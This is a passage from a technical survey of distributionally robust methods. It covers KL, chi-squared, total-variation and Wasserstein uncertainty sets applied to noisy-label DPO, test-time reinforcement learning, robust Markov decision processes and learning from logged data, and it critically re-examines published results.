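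Reweighting toward low losses can offset the effect of random label flips. *ROPO* (2024), which presents another method for noisy preferences, proves that if each label flips with probability η, plain DPO learns a preference probability of p + (1 − 2p)η instead of the true p. With p = 0.9, flipping 40% of labels lowers the learned probability to 0.58 and the margin from 2.20 to 0.32. Dr. DPO restores the margin to 2.20 at τ = 1.17, or at τ = 3.2 when 10% of labels are flipped. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that the best τ falls as the noise rises.

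At the default of τ = 1, though, the formula has no finite solution. The objective is linear in σ(m), so the policy does best by giving the majority's choice a probability of 1, even if the majority is only 51%. Below τ = 1, the policy can settle into complete agreement with either the majority or the minority, depending on where it starts. At τ = 0.5 and q = 0.6, a policy that starts with a margin below −0.41 ends up agreeing with the minority. Real training stops long before margins become infinite, and a network can't fit each comparison separately, so these results show the direction of the effect but not its size.

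### When the rare pair is correct

The calculation for the batch didn't use the fact that pair 4 was mislabelled, so Dr. DPO would cut its share of the pull from 54% to 16% even if the label were correct. Suppose most prompts in a dataset call for a detailed answer, a few call for one word, and the annotators judged both kinds correctly. A policy that has learned to prefer long answers will fit the pairs for the one-word prompts badly, so Dr. DPO will give those pairs little weight. This makes it harder for the policy to learn when a one-word answer is better.

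The same applies to people with unusual tastes. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their own method treats minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic language or following instructions, where people mostly share a standard, but potentially harmful in discussions of opinion. For those discussions, they recommend distributionally robust methods that protect under-represented groups by giving more weight to high losses. A developer therefore has to decide what most high-loss pairs are before choosing whether to give them more or less weight.

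### Label-flipping experiments

Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in up to 40% of the training pairs. All runs used β = 0.1, and Dr. DPO used τ = 1. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the trained policy's implicit reward favoured the response people preferred. rDPO corrects the DPO loss for an assumed flip rate.

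| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO is more accurate than DPO at every noise level, by 2.6 to 4.1 points. But its accuracy falls by 7.4 points as the share of flipped labels rises from 0 to 40%, nearly as much as DPO's 8.4, so most of its advantage is present even without flipped labels. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original data are noisy, which is plausible because Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the labels in this dataset are wrong. Sharper preferences could also account for some of the gain.

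GPT-4 also compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% with no labels flipped to 49.0% with 40% of them flipped, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. This rise is strange because flipping labels only removes information, and Dr. DPO's accuracy fell over the same range. Its win rate also rose at another sampling temperature, from 53.6% to 56.7%. Dr. DPO's 12.7-point lead over DPO at 40% flips therefore probably overstates how well it filters out wrong labels.

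Since low-loss weighting resembles a smaller β, a fair comparison should also vary β in DPO. Wu and colleagues varied it in a film-review task with 40% of labels flipped, and a smaller β did not restore DPO's noise-free performance. In the dialogue task with 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO's policy was slightly closer to the reference policy than DPO's, with a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32, so moving further from the reference policy does not explain the gain there.

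Other groups have found smaller benefits. With 40% of labels flipped in a multilingual dialogue dataset, Fujisawa and colleagues measured win rates of 60.6% for Dr. DPO and 58.0% for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, and 62.0% and 60.2% on a 12-billion-parameter one. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared several methods with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using a reward model as the judge. Dr. DPO won 50.3% of comparisons on average, practically a tie. With 20% or 30% of labels flipped in two other datasets, it won between 50.6% and 54.3% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data.

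Both groups were promoting competing methods and may not have tuned τ carefully, but their results still make a large general advantage for Dr. DPO unlikely. Cho and colleagues' own method reduces the weight of suspicious pairs and also trains on some of them with the labels reversed. With 30% of labels flipped, it won 72.3% and 69.5% of comparisons with DPO on the same two datasets. In a test on unflipped data, a version that only reduced weights scored 53.4%, against 59.0% for the full method. A flipped pair still contains information about which response is better, and low-loss weighting discards it.

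### Majority votes as labels

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted Dr. DPO to labels generated by the model itself. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on test questions without seeing their answers. It samples 32 responses to each question and treats the most common final answer as correct. Each preference pair consists of a response with that answer and one with a different answer.

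The vote can go wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong or because the sample happens to favour another answer. Wang and colleagues analyse the case of two possible answers, where the model gives its likelier one with probability p. The chance that the majority of n samples differs from this answer is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). With 32 samples, this bound is 0.53 at p = 0.6 and 0.003 at p = 0.8. More samples make the vote more likely to match the model's likelier answer, even when that answer is wrong.

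Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, draws a separate KL ball around each prompt's pairs and leaves the mix of prompts alone. The loss for a prompt is the Dr. DPO loss over its own pairs, with temperature

τ = τ₀κ,

where κ is the share of the 32 responses that agree with the majority and τ₀ = 2. If 24 responses agree, τ is 1.5, and if 12 agree, it is 0.75. A weak majority thus tilts the weights more sharply toward pairs that the policy already fits. These pairs have small gradients, so the intended effect is a smaller step on doubtful questions.

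Reweighting pairs within a prompt can't remove a wrong label, because all the pairs for a prompt rely on the same vote. It can only reduce the size of the step, and in this algorithm it can barely do that. The reference policy at each step is the policy that generated the responses, so every margin starts at zero and all pairs start with equal weight and equal gradient strength, whatever the temperature τ is. The temperature matters only to the extent that the policy moves before the next batch of responses.

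Wang and colleagues compared PC-Dr.DPO with three other test-time methods, using five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and six mathematics and science benchmarks. PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of the other methods in 24 of 30 settings, counting 18 wins, four ties and two settings in which training collapsed under every method. On competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, it won with all five models, by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

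These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reweighting, because PC-Dr.DPO also changes how the votes are counted and replays old responses to prevent forgetting. Holding the temperature constant lowered one model's accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on a set of 83 problems and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. The larger drop is about three problems, so it could be due to chance.

When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, almost none of its majority answers were correct. Agreement among its responses still rose toward 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero. In principle, the temperature rule makes this wrong-majority case worse, because growing agreement raises τ and makes training less cautious.

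### Is DPO itself distributionally robust?

Wu and colleagues make a further claim, that ordinary DPO already performs DRO on the reward. They begin with the problem

maximise E_π[r] subject to D(π‖π_ref) ≤ ρ.

The reference policy is the nominal distribution, and the trained policy varies within the KL ball around it. The solution is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), from which DPO follows. On this reading, the supervised data behind the reference policy may be poor, and DPO protects against this by searching the surrounding ball. When the ball's radius ρ is small, β is about √(Var(r)/(2ρ)), with the variance taken under the reference policy, so a noisier reference policy calls for a larger radius and a smaller β.

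Their experiments fit this prediction. When they trained the reference policy on low-quality film reviews, DPO did better with β = 0.01 than with β = 0.1. In the dialogue task, they trained the reference policy on data in which rejected responses replaced some of the preferred ones, and the best β fell as the share of replacements rose.

The objection is that the policy moves within the KL ball to increase its reward. In the earlier two-action example, the trained policy takes the better action 73% of the time instead of 50%, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. An adversary confined to the same ball would lower that share to 27%. The value of the penalised problem, β log E_ref[exp(r/β)], has the same form as the optimistic reward formula for uncertain scores.

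Wu and colleagues reply in an appendix that the quantity DRO maximises varies between applications, and that the minimisation takes place when RLHF fits the reward model. But that step minimises the reward model's error on the comparisons, and the policy then maximises the fitted reward. Neither step involves choosing a distribution to make the other's result worse. A simpler explanation for the experiments is that moving further away from the reference policy helps when that policy is bad.

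The two interpretations imply opposite choices of β. KL-regularised policies are provably robust to an adversary that alters the rewards, and a larger β protects against larger changes. On Wu and colleagues' reading, β should be smaller when there is more noise. That is sensible if the noise is in the reference policy and the reward is reliable, but it exposes the policy to more over-optimisation if the reward is in doubt.

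## Uncertain transitions and logged data in reinforcement learning

A robot that learned to walk in simulation may fall on a real floor, even if its reward function is perfect, because the same motor command has a different effect there. Robust reinforcement learning prepares the policy for such differences by letting the adversary change what happens after each action.

### The robust Bellman update

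A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a distribution P over the next state s′, which depends on s and a. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the policy effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The value V(s) is the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from state s, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

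V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ E_P[V(s′)] }.

Value iteration starts with any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less. The robust version draws a separate KL ball around the next-state distribution of every state and action:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ min over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[V(s′)] }.

The inner minimum equals the maximum of −τ log E_P[exp(−V(s′)/τ)] − τρ over τ > 0, by the dual formula for rewards. Each update therefore needs a search over only τ, a single number.

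Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The immediate reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and ρ is 0.1. The ordinary update gives the shortcut a value of 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. For the robust update, the dual formula reaches its maximum of 7.43 at τ = 8.8, compared with 6.60 at τ = 4 and 6.74 at τ = 20. At this maximum, the adversary raises the probability of the bad state from 10% to about 26%, which lowers the shortcut's value to 1 + 0.9 × 7.43 = 7.69.

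A longer route has the same immediate reward and always leads to a state worth 8, so its value is 8.2. The ordinary policy takes the shortcut, and the robust policy takes the longer route. The adversary can't lower the value of the longer route, because a KL ball around a deterministic transition contains no other distribution.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently showed that bisection finds τ in this calculation and that robustness multiplies the computing time by only a logarithmic factor. In Iyengar's tests with a quadratic approximation to the KL ball, γ = 0.9 and 500 states, standard and robust value iteration both took about 150 sweeps, but the robust version took a little under twice as long. With 2,000 states, it took almost five times as long as the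 standard version.

Iyengar also gives a rule for choosing the radius ρ so that each ball contains the true next-state distribution with a chosen probability. With k possible next states and n observations of an action, ρ is c/(2n), where c is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For 100 next states, 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, ρ is 0.062. The rule described earlier, which covers only the optimal value and not the whole distribution, would give 0.0019. If a possible next state never appears in the data, no radius is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution.

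Iyengar tested the method on problems of deciding when to stop a random process. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one under the estimated transitions, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The higher worst-case value is weak evidence that the method is useful, because the robust policy is chosen to maximise that value. The experiment also generated the true transitions, but neither measure uses them.

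### Why rectangularity helps, and what it costs

Because each state-action pair has its own ball, the adversary's choice for one pair doesn't limit its choices for the others. This property is called rectangularity. It lets the adversary make every later state as bad as possible, whatever it does now. The worst-case total reward is therefore the immediate reward plus the lowest average of the next states' worst-case values that any distribution in the ball allows, so the problem splits into one small minimisation per state-action pair.

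Without rectangularity, the worst distribution for one step might rule out the worst one for the next, so the update could combine two distributions that can't both be true. The calculated value would still be a valid lower bound, but it could be far too low.

Suppose a robot's route has 100 steps, each in a different state, and the robot stumbled in 10 of 100 trials at each step. A 95% KL ball around each estimate has a radius of 0.0192, which lets the adversary raise the chance of stumbling to 16.4%. The robust calculation uses this higher chance at every step, giving an expected total of 16.4 stumbles. But if the errors in the 100 estimates are independent, they mostly cancel, and the upper 95% limit on the expected total is only 10.6.

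The higher figure is more realistic when all the errors have one cause, such as a floor more slippery than the simulated one. But a shared cause can make some steps harder and others easier. For example, a heavier load might slow a robot's starts but steady it in the wind. A rectangular adversary can still combine the slow starts of a heavy load with the instability of a light one.

A second concern is that a rectangular adversary may change the transitions every time the robot returns to a state, whereas real transitions are often fixed but unknown. Iyengar proves that this makes no difference to the value of a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that, in the discounted problem, one fixed set of transitions within the balls holds even the best policy to the guaranteed value. A policy that learns the true transitions along the way therefore can't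 improve on that guarantee, and learning helps only when the real transitions are less harmful than this worst case.

### How much data the robust policy needs

The early papers worked out the computing time but not how much data it takes to find a good robust policy. Later work usually assumes a generative model, a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. The goal is a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best achievable. For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples.

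The robust problem can be harder because the adversary may put a lot of weight on transitions that are rare under P, which makes errors in estimating their probabilities matter more. The bounds therefore depend on p, the smallest positive transition probability. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier bounds, the first of which contained exp(1/(1 − γ)), about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. Later analyses replaced this factor with powers of 1/p. The best earlier bound was SA/(p(1 − γ)⁴ε²), which doesn't shrink as the radius goes to zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

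The paper's new upper bound removes this anomaly. For ρ up to 1, it is the ordinary sample count multiplied by

min{ exp(2ρ/p), 1 + 2√ρ/p, 2/p } + √ρ/(1 − γ).

The first term is the number of samples needed because some transitions are rare, and the second is the additional number needed for a long horizon. The improvement comes from a tighter analysis of standard robust value iteration. This analysis relates the sampling error in each update to the variance of the values under the worst-case transitions. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the number of samples any algorithm needs. The table gives the results for γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 as multiples of the ordinary sample count, leaving out constants and logarithms.

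| Radius ρ | Best earlier upper bound | New upper bound | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 17 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 96 | 11 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 300 | 272 |

A small radius therefore requires almost no extra data, while any method needs a lot of data at a radius of 1. Once the radius exceeds log(1/p), which is 4.6 here, the requirement drops to about SA/p samples, whatever the value of ε. The adversary can then move all the probability to the worst possible next state, so the learner needs to know only which next states are possible, and this takes much less data to learn. However, the resulting policy doesn't depend on how likely each next state is.

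The bounds are still far apart when some transitions are very rare. With p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.01, the upper bound is about 200,000 times the lower one, which is more than the largest gap stated in the paper's introduction (10,000 for these values). The bound also doesn't apply directly to a robot's physical state, which is continuous and so has no smallest transition probability.

### An early method that perturbs the actions

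*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) places the KL ball around the policy's action distribution instead of the transitions. The algorithm estimates each state's value as if the policy took its worse actions more often, with probabilities proportional to π(a|s) exp(−value/τ). This is meant to avoid dangerous exploration while the value estimates are still poor. The radius shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state, so the method converges to the ordinary optimal policy.

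The practical version of the method subtracts a multiple of the variance of the action values. On two simulated walking tasks, its average return was about the same as that of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and the standard deviation of its return was 76% and 78% lower.

The method protects against a narrow kind of error. If a policy always takes the same action in a state, its KL ball contains only itself, so the method can't account for any uncertainty about that action. The convergence theorem also sets the radius to zero in states the policy has visited less often than average, which removes the protection where the estimates are probably worst.

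### Robust adversarial policy optimisation

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) addresses uncertain transitions. A practical difficulty is that most physics simulators are deterministic, so a KL ball around a single simulator's next-state distribution contains only that distribution. The paper's method, RAPO, uses two adversaries and an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters, such as mass and friction.

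1. The first adversary acts on each step. RAPO samples several next states from the ensemble, estimates their values, and replaces the average with the dual formula. A small neural network predicts the temperature τ from the current state and, optionally, the action. PPO then trains the policy on the resulting values.

2. The second adversary reweights whole simulators. RAPO scores each one by the average value of the next states it produces, and gives it a weight proportional to its prior weight times exp(−score/temperature). Bisection finds the temperature at which the weights reach a chosen divergence from the prior.

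Reweighting whole simulators partly avoids the excessive caution that rectangularity causes, because each simulator combines physical effects that can occur together. However, the adversary acts at each step, so it can still mix outcomes from different simulators.

A small error in the network's prediction of τ has little effect, because the dual formula is flat near its maximum. In the shortcut example, using τ = 8 instead of 8.8 changes the worst-case average by only 0.01. The network may not be necessary, however, since the printed algorithm corrects the network's output by bisection anyway. The training loss also pushes the dual formula's value down, although the right τ maximises it.

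Kim and Sreenath tested a simulated two-legged walker, varying mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. RAPO matched PPO within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2 and had higher returns than the other methods outside it. Removing either adversary reduced performance outside the range, and removing both reduced it most.

The other task was to fly a drone so that a load hanging from it followed a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg on cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load on a 1 m cable, with disturbances twice as strong. In the table, domain randomisation means PPO trained on randomly varied simulators. EPOpt concentrates on the worst training runs, and RARL trains against a second policy that applies disturbing forces.

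| Method | Crashes, harder test | Tracking error, harder test (cm) | Tracking error, training conditions (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO lost almost no accuracy in the training conditions and was much more accurate in the harder test. The tracking errors leave out crashed flights, which favours the methods that crashed more, so the real difference is probably larger. The crash rates are less reliable. The paper reports that they come from 20 flights, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. If RAPO made 20 flights without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14%.

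The KL guarantee doesn't explain this result, because reweighting loads below 0.25 kg can't produce a load of 0.5 kg. Training on the hardest simulators in the ensemble seems to have produced a policy that also works outside the ensemble.

### Learning from logged decisions

Sometimes a policy can't try actions during training and has to learn from a log of another policy's decisions. The log contains the outcome of each chosen action but not the outcomes the other actions would have had. The standard correction weights each logged decision by π(a|x)/π₀(a|x), where π₀ is the policy that made the decisions and π is the new one.

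These weights favour rarely tried actions whose logged results were good by chance. Suppose a log of 10,000 decisions contains action A 100 times, with a success rate of 60%, and action B 9,900 times, with a success rate of 55%. A policy that always chooses A has an estimated success rate of 60%, but the estimate depends on only 100 records, each with a weight of 100. With a KL ball of the 95% radius around the log, the worst-case estimate is 45.5% for A and 54% for B, so the robust policy chooses B.

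Faury and colleagues introduced this use of distributionally robust optimisation in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. They showed that it includes an older method, which penalises the variance of the weighted estimate, as a special case, and they proposed a KL ball as an alternative. For a small ball the two methods are nearly the same, since the worst case adds about σ√(2ρ) to the estimated loss.

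The ball protects against sampling error only among the recorded outcomes. If every recorded decision had a loss of 1, a policy that chose only unrecorded actions would have a weighted loss of zero on each one, so its estimated loss would be zero and the adversary could not raise it.

Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, considers a different risk, that the people affected by the policy differ from those in the data. The policy decides whom to treat, for example with job training, and the adversary changes the mix of people within a KL ball. The method first estimates how much each person would benefit from treatment. It predicts their outcome with and without treatment, then corrects the difference using their actual outcome and their probability of receiving treatment.

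This correction makes the estimate doubly robust, so errors in the predicted outcomes do little harm if the treatment probabilities are accurate, and vice versa. If the two errors shrink as n^(−b) and n^(−c), their combined effect shrinks as n^(−(b+c)). The remaining shortfall in the policy's worst-case benefit shrinks roughly as 1/√n, with a constant that grows as exp(ρ).

Mandal's main result is a faster rate when few people have a treatment effect near zero, so that most decisions are clear-cut. If the share of people with an effect smaller than t is at most proportional to t^α, the shortfall shrinks roughly as

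n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)),

provided that the errors in the estimated benefits shrink at least as fast. At α = 1 the exponent is −2/3, so halving the shortfall takes 2.8 times as much data instead of four times. As α grows, the requirement approaches twice as much data.

To prove this, Mandal estimates the adversary's temperature on one part of the data and chooses the policy on another. Mandal's reason for the split is that the usual estimate of the worst case has a bias of order 1/√n, which would cancel the gain. This is probably too pessimistic for a KL ball. The proof also assumes that the best temperature stays away from zero and that the size of the treatment effects varies, and under those conditions the usual bias should be of order 1/n, so the extra split may not be necessary.

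The fast rate also assumes that the policy class includes the rule "treat everyone who benefits". That rule is best for each person separately, so it is best for every mix of people, and the robust and ordinary problems then have the same ideal solution. Robustness changes the ideal policy only when the policy has to be simpler than that rule, for example because it can use the answers to only two questions about each person.

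The experiment trained such simple policies, here small decision trees, on synthetic data modelled on a Californian job-training programme. The KL method and one based on conditional value at risk both beat ordinary training in the three training counties. In the three test counties, Mandal reports a clear gain only for the conditional value at risk method. The main difference between the two groups of counties was that treatment helped better-educated people in the training counties and harmed them in the test counties. A ball over the mix of people doesn't include that change, so the experiment tests something other than the theorem.

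### When this matters for language models

Transitions are certain when a language model writes a single reply, but not when it uses tools or talks with people. A command may time out, a search may return an outdated page, and a user may misunderstand a question. The policy KL penalty doesn't address these risks, because its adversary changes only the rewards.

The robust update would then apply only to steps where something outside the model responds. Suppose a command works 99% of the time in the training environment, for a value of 1, and deletes important files 1% of the time, for a value of −10. Its average value is 0.89. With ρ = 0.05, the adversary can raise the failure rate to 5.5%, which lowers the average to 0.39. The policy would then make a backup first if doing so guaranteed a value of 0.8.

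None of the experiments in this section trained a language model. Applying these methods to one would take a lot of computation, because estimating a worst case requires several possible responses to the same action, so the training environment would have to save its state and repeat the action from there. Simulating several kinds of user and giving more weight to those the model serves worst, as RAPO does with its simulators, looks more practical.

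Learning from logged conversations is difficult for a different reason. The theory assumes that the old policy had a reasonable chance of making each choice, but long responses quickly break this assumption. If a new model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability only 5% higher than the old model did, the response gets a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few such responses would dominate the estimate even before the adversary changed anything.

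## What a KL ball leaves out, and the alternatives

The KL adversaries described so far can only reweight scores, examples or next states that P already contains, because adding new ones would make the divergence from P infinite. *3D-Learning* (2026), which trains predictors for use in later decisions, criticises KL balls for this restriction, which narrows the set of distributions and weakens the protection when real situations fall outside the training data. In RLHF, the most damaging errors may not be detectable from any reward model in the ensemble.

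### A flaw that every reward model shares

Suppose ten reward models all learned from raters who favour confident answers. This flaw is realistic, as Wang and colleagues cite evidence in their paper on Wasserstein regret that human feedback over-rewards assertiveness. Response F is a confident but wrong answer with a true value of −1. Five models score it 0.85 and five score it 0.95. Response B, from the earlier example, is a sound answer that all ten models correctly score 0.5.

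With no adversary, F is worth 0.9. At a radius of log 2 (about 0.69 nats), the adversary has moved all the weight to the five lower scores, and F is worth 0.85. Larger radii don't lower this value, so F beats B however pessimistic the training is.

Replacing the ten scores with a normal distribution removes this floor but barely helps. The standard deviation of F's scores is only 0.05, so the deduction of σ√(2ρ) lowers F to B's level only when the radius ρ reaches 32 nats. The same radius would take 6.4 points off response A, whose scores merely vary more between models.

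Another option is to add a bad outcome to P by hand, such as a 1% chance that any response is really worth −1. This lets the adversary reach F's true value, but it also lowers B, and F does not fall below B at any radius. The ranking reverses only if someone suspects confident answers in particular and builds that suspicion into P.

### Pricing rare outcomes

KL divergence belongs to a family of measures called φ-divergences, which have the form

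D_φ(Q‖P) = E_P[φ(Q/P)].

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists φ(t) = t log t, which gives KL, and φ(t) = (t − 1)², which gives the chi-squared divergence. Another choice, φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, gives total variation, which is simply the share of probability that the adversary moves. (Some papers halve the chi-squared divergence, so their radii aren't directly comparable with these.)

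In practice, the divergences differ mainly in how much they increase when a rare outcome becomes common. In the table, each divergence's radius lets the adversary raise a group from 10% of P to 25%. The other rows show how far the same radius lets it raise rarer groups.

| Share under P | KL, ρ = 0.092 | Chi-squared, ρ = 0.25 | Total variation, ρ = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
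| 1% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 15.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row restricts Q to the support of P. A total variation ball can also be defined without this restriction, and the adversary could then give 15% of the probability to an outcome that P rules out.

Chi-squared balls also handle heavy tails better. The worst-case mean loss is at most μ + σ√ρ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss under P. For a small ball around a bounded loss, the adversary reaches this limit by weighting each outcome by 1 + √ρ(ℓ − μ)/σ relative to P. These weights grow linearly with the loss, rather than exponentially as in a KL ball, so the worst case is finite whenever the variance is. For example, a loss that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ fails the tail condition for KL balls but has a finite worst case here. In Sahu and Wells's tests on human comparisons, the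 chi-squared version of REBEL beat the KL version by less than a point.

### Total variation in RLHF and DPO

A total-variation adversary has a simple strategy. It takes a share ρ of the probability from the outcomes with the lowest losses and gives it to the outcome with the highest loss, so the worst-case loss is

ρ × (highest loss) + (1 − ρ) × (average loss of the hardest 1 − ρ of outcomes).

This set is also common in robust reinforcement learning. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) puts such a ball around each next-state distribution and computes the worst case using only averages under the nominal transitions.

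Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply total variation to reward models, PPO and DPO. Their adversary only reweights examples within each batch, so it can't add new ones under any definition of total variation. At ρ = 0.4, the easiest 40% of the batch gets no weight and the hardest example gets more than 40% of the total weight.

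They trained models with 2 billion parameters on a public collection of preference data and tested them on other datasets. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, robust training at ρ = 0.4 raised average accuracy from 71.8% to 74.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from one of the seven subsets in the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 71.1%. Average accuracy on the other six reasoning subsets fell slightly.

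For DPO, the improvement extended to the dataset that supplied the training examples:

| Radius ρ | Same dataset as training | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 60.9 | 69.0 | 61.2 |
| 0.4 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| 0.8 | 65.6 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| 1.0 | 65.1 | 56.5 | 64.7 |

At ρ = 1, the policy learns from only the hardest pair in each batch, and its score on HHH Alignment drops by 12.5 points. It still beats ordinary DPO by 4.2 points on data like its training data. There was no shift in that data, so protection against a shift can't explain the improvement. The improvement may have occurred because badly fitted pairs have larger gradients, so the robust runs moved further with the same learning rate. Comparing them with DPO at several learning rates would test this.

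The gains were less consistent for PPO. On MT-Bench, the robust version gained 4.9 points at ρ = 0.1 but no more than 1.2 at any other radius.

### Balls around preference probabilities

An adversary over whole preference pairs can make some prompts more common as well as changing what people prefer. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that developers control the prompts and responses but never fully know people's preferences, so the adversary should change only the latter. Its method, DPO-PRO, starts with an estimate q of the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂. It draws a chi-squared ball around each q, and the worst case within this ball is

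q ± √(ρq(1 − q)),

cut off at 0 and 1. The sign is the one that goes against the policy's current preference. A KL ball would work too, but finding its edge takes a short numerical search.

DPO-PRO affects the policy differently from KLDPO, which shrinks every margin by the same factor. If the policy can fit every comparison, DPO-PRO moves each preference probability q toward one half by √(ρq(1 − q)), but never past it. At ρ = 0.1, the policy keeps most of a 90% preference, which becomes 80.5%, but ignores a 60% preference, which becomes exactly 50%.

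When each pair has a single label, q is 0 or 1. The restriction on support then leaves only q in the ball, so DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. To differ from DPO, the method needs several votes per pair, a judge that gives probabilities, or an artificial adjustment such as replacing 1 with 0.95.

In the main experiment, a reward model supplied the preference probabilities for training a small language model, Phi-3-mini. The researchers mixed each probability with the probability of the opposite preference to simulate label flips. The table shows how often the trained model's response scored higher than the preferred response in the dataset.

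| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The paper reports that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level, but both other methods beat it at 30%. The result at 60% is also weaker than it looks, because DPO-PRO probably won only because learning nothing is better than learning reversed preferences. With more than half the labels flipped, the training data favour the worse response, and every probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At ρ = 0.1, each ball then includes 0.5, so the best policy under DPO-PRO's objective is the one it started from.

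A second experiment trained a model to write reward functions for allocating phone calls in an Indian maternal-health programme. With no labels flipped, DPO-PRO's win rate was 35.3%, against 55.0% for DPO. With 30% flipped, it was 63.9%, against 45.0%. It is hard to see why noisier labels would nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so these figures may be weak evidence about robustness.

### Moving outcomes instead of reweighting them

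A Wasserstein adversary pays for how far it moves probability, regardless of how rare the destination is. The simplest version of the distance is

W(P,Q) = inf over couplings of E[d(z,z′)],

where a coupling is a plan for turning P into Q by moving probability from each outcome z to outcomes z′, and d is the distance between them. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, a ball of radius δ raises the expected loss by at most Lδ. The ball includes outcomes that nobody has observed. *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a paper on financial planning, contrasts it in this respect with sets that only reweight known scenarios.

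With a radius of 1.9, a Wasserstein adversary can lower the score of response F to its true value of −1. But if every response has its own ball of this radius, B's score falls by 1.9 too, and F stays ahead. Putting B ahead therefore requires a distance that not only allows new outcomes but also counts a drop in F's score as smaller than an equal drop in B's. Choosing such a distance again requires some idea of what the reward models get wrong.

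Choosing a distance is even harder for text, because inserting "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but can reverse its meaning. Mandal and colleagues leave distances designed for text to future work. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Wasserstein balls around preference data to those used around transitions in robust control. Xu and colleagues developed a Wasserstein version of DPO alongside KLDPO.

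### A hybrid of KL and Wasserstein

A Wasserstein ball can make a rare disaster many times more likely at little cost if the disaster lies close to ordinary outcomes. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, met this problem in planning power systems, where rare events such as long spells without wind can dominate the plan. They measure distance by

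(1 − w)W(P,Q) + wD(Q‖P),

where w is between 0 and 1. The KL term charges for large relative increases in probability.

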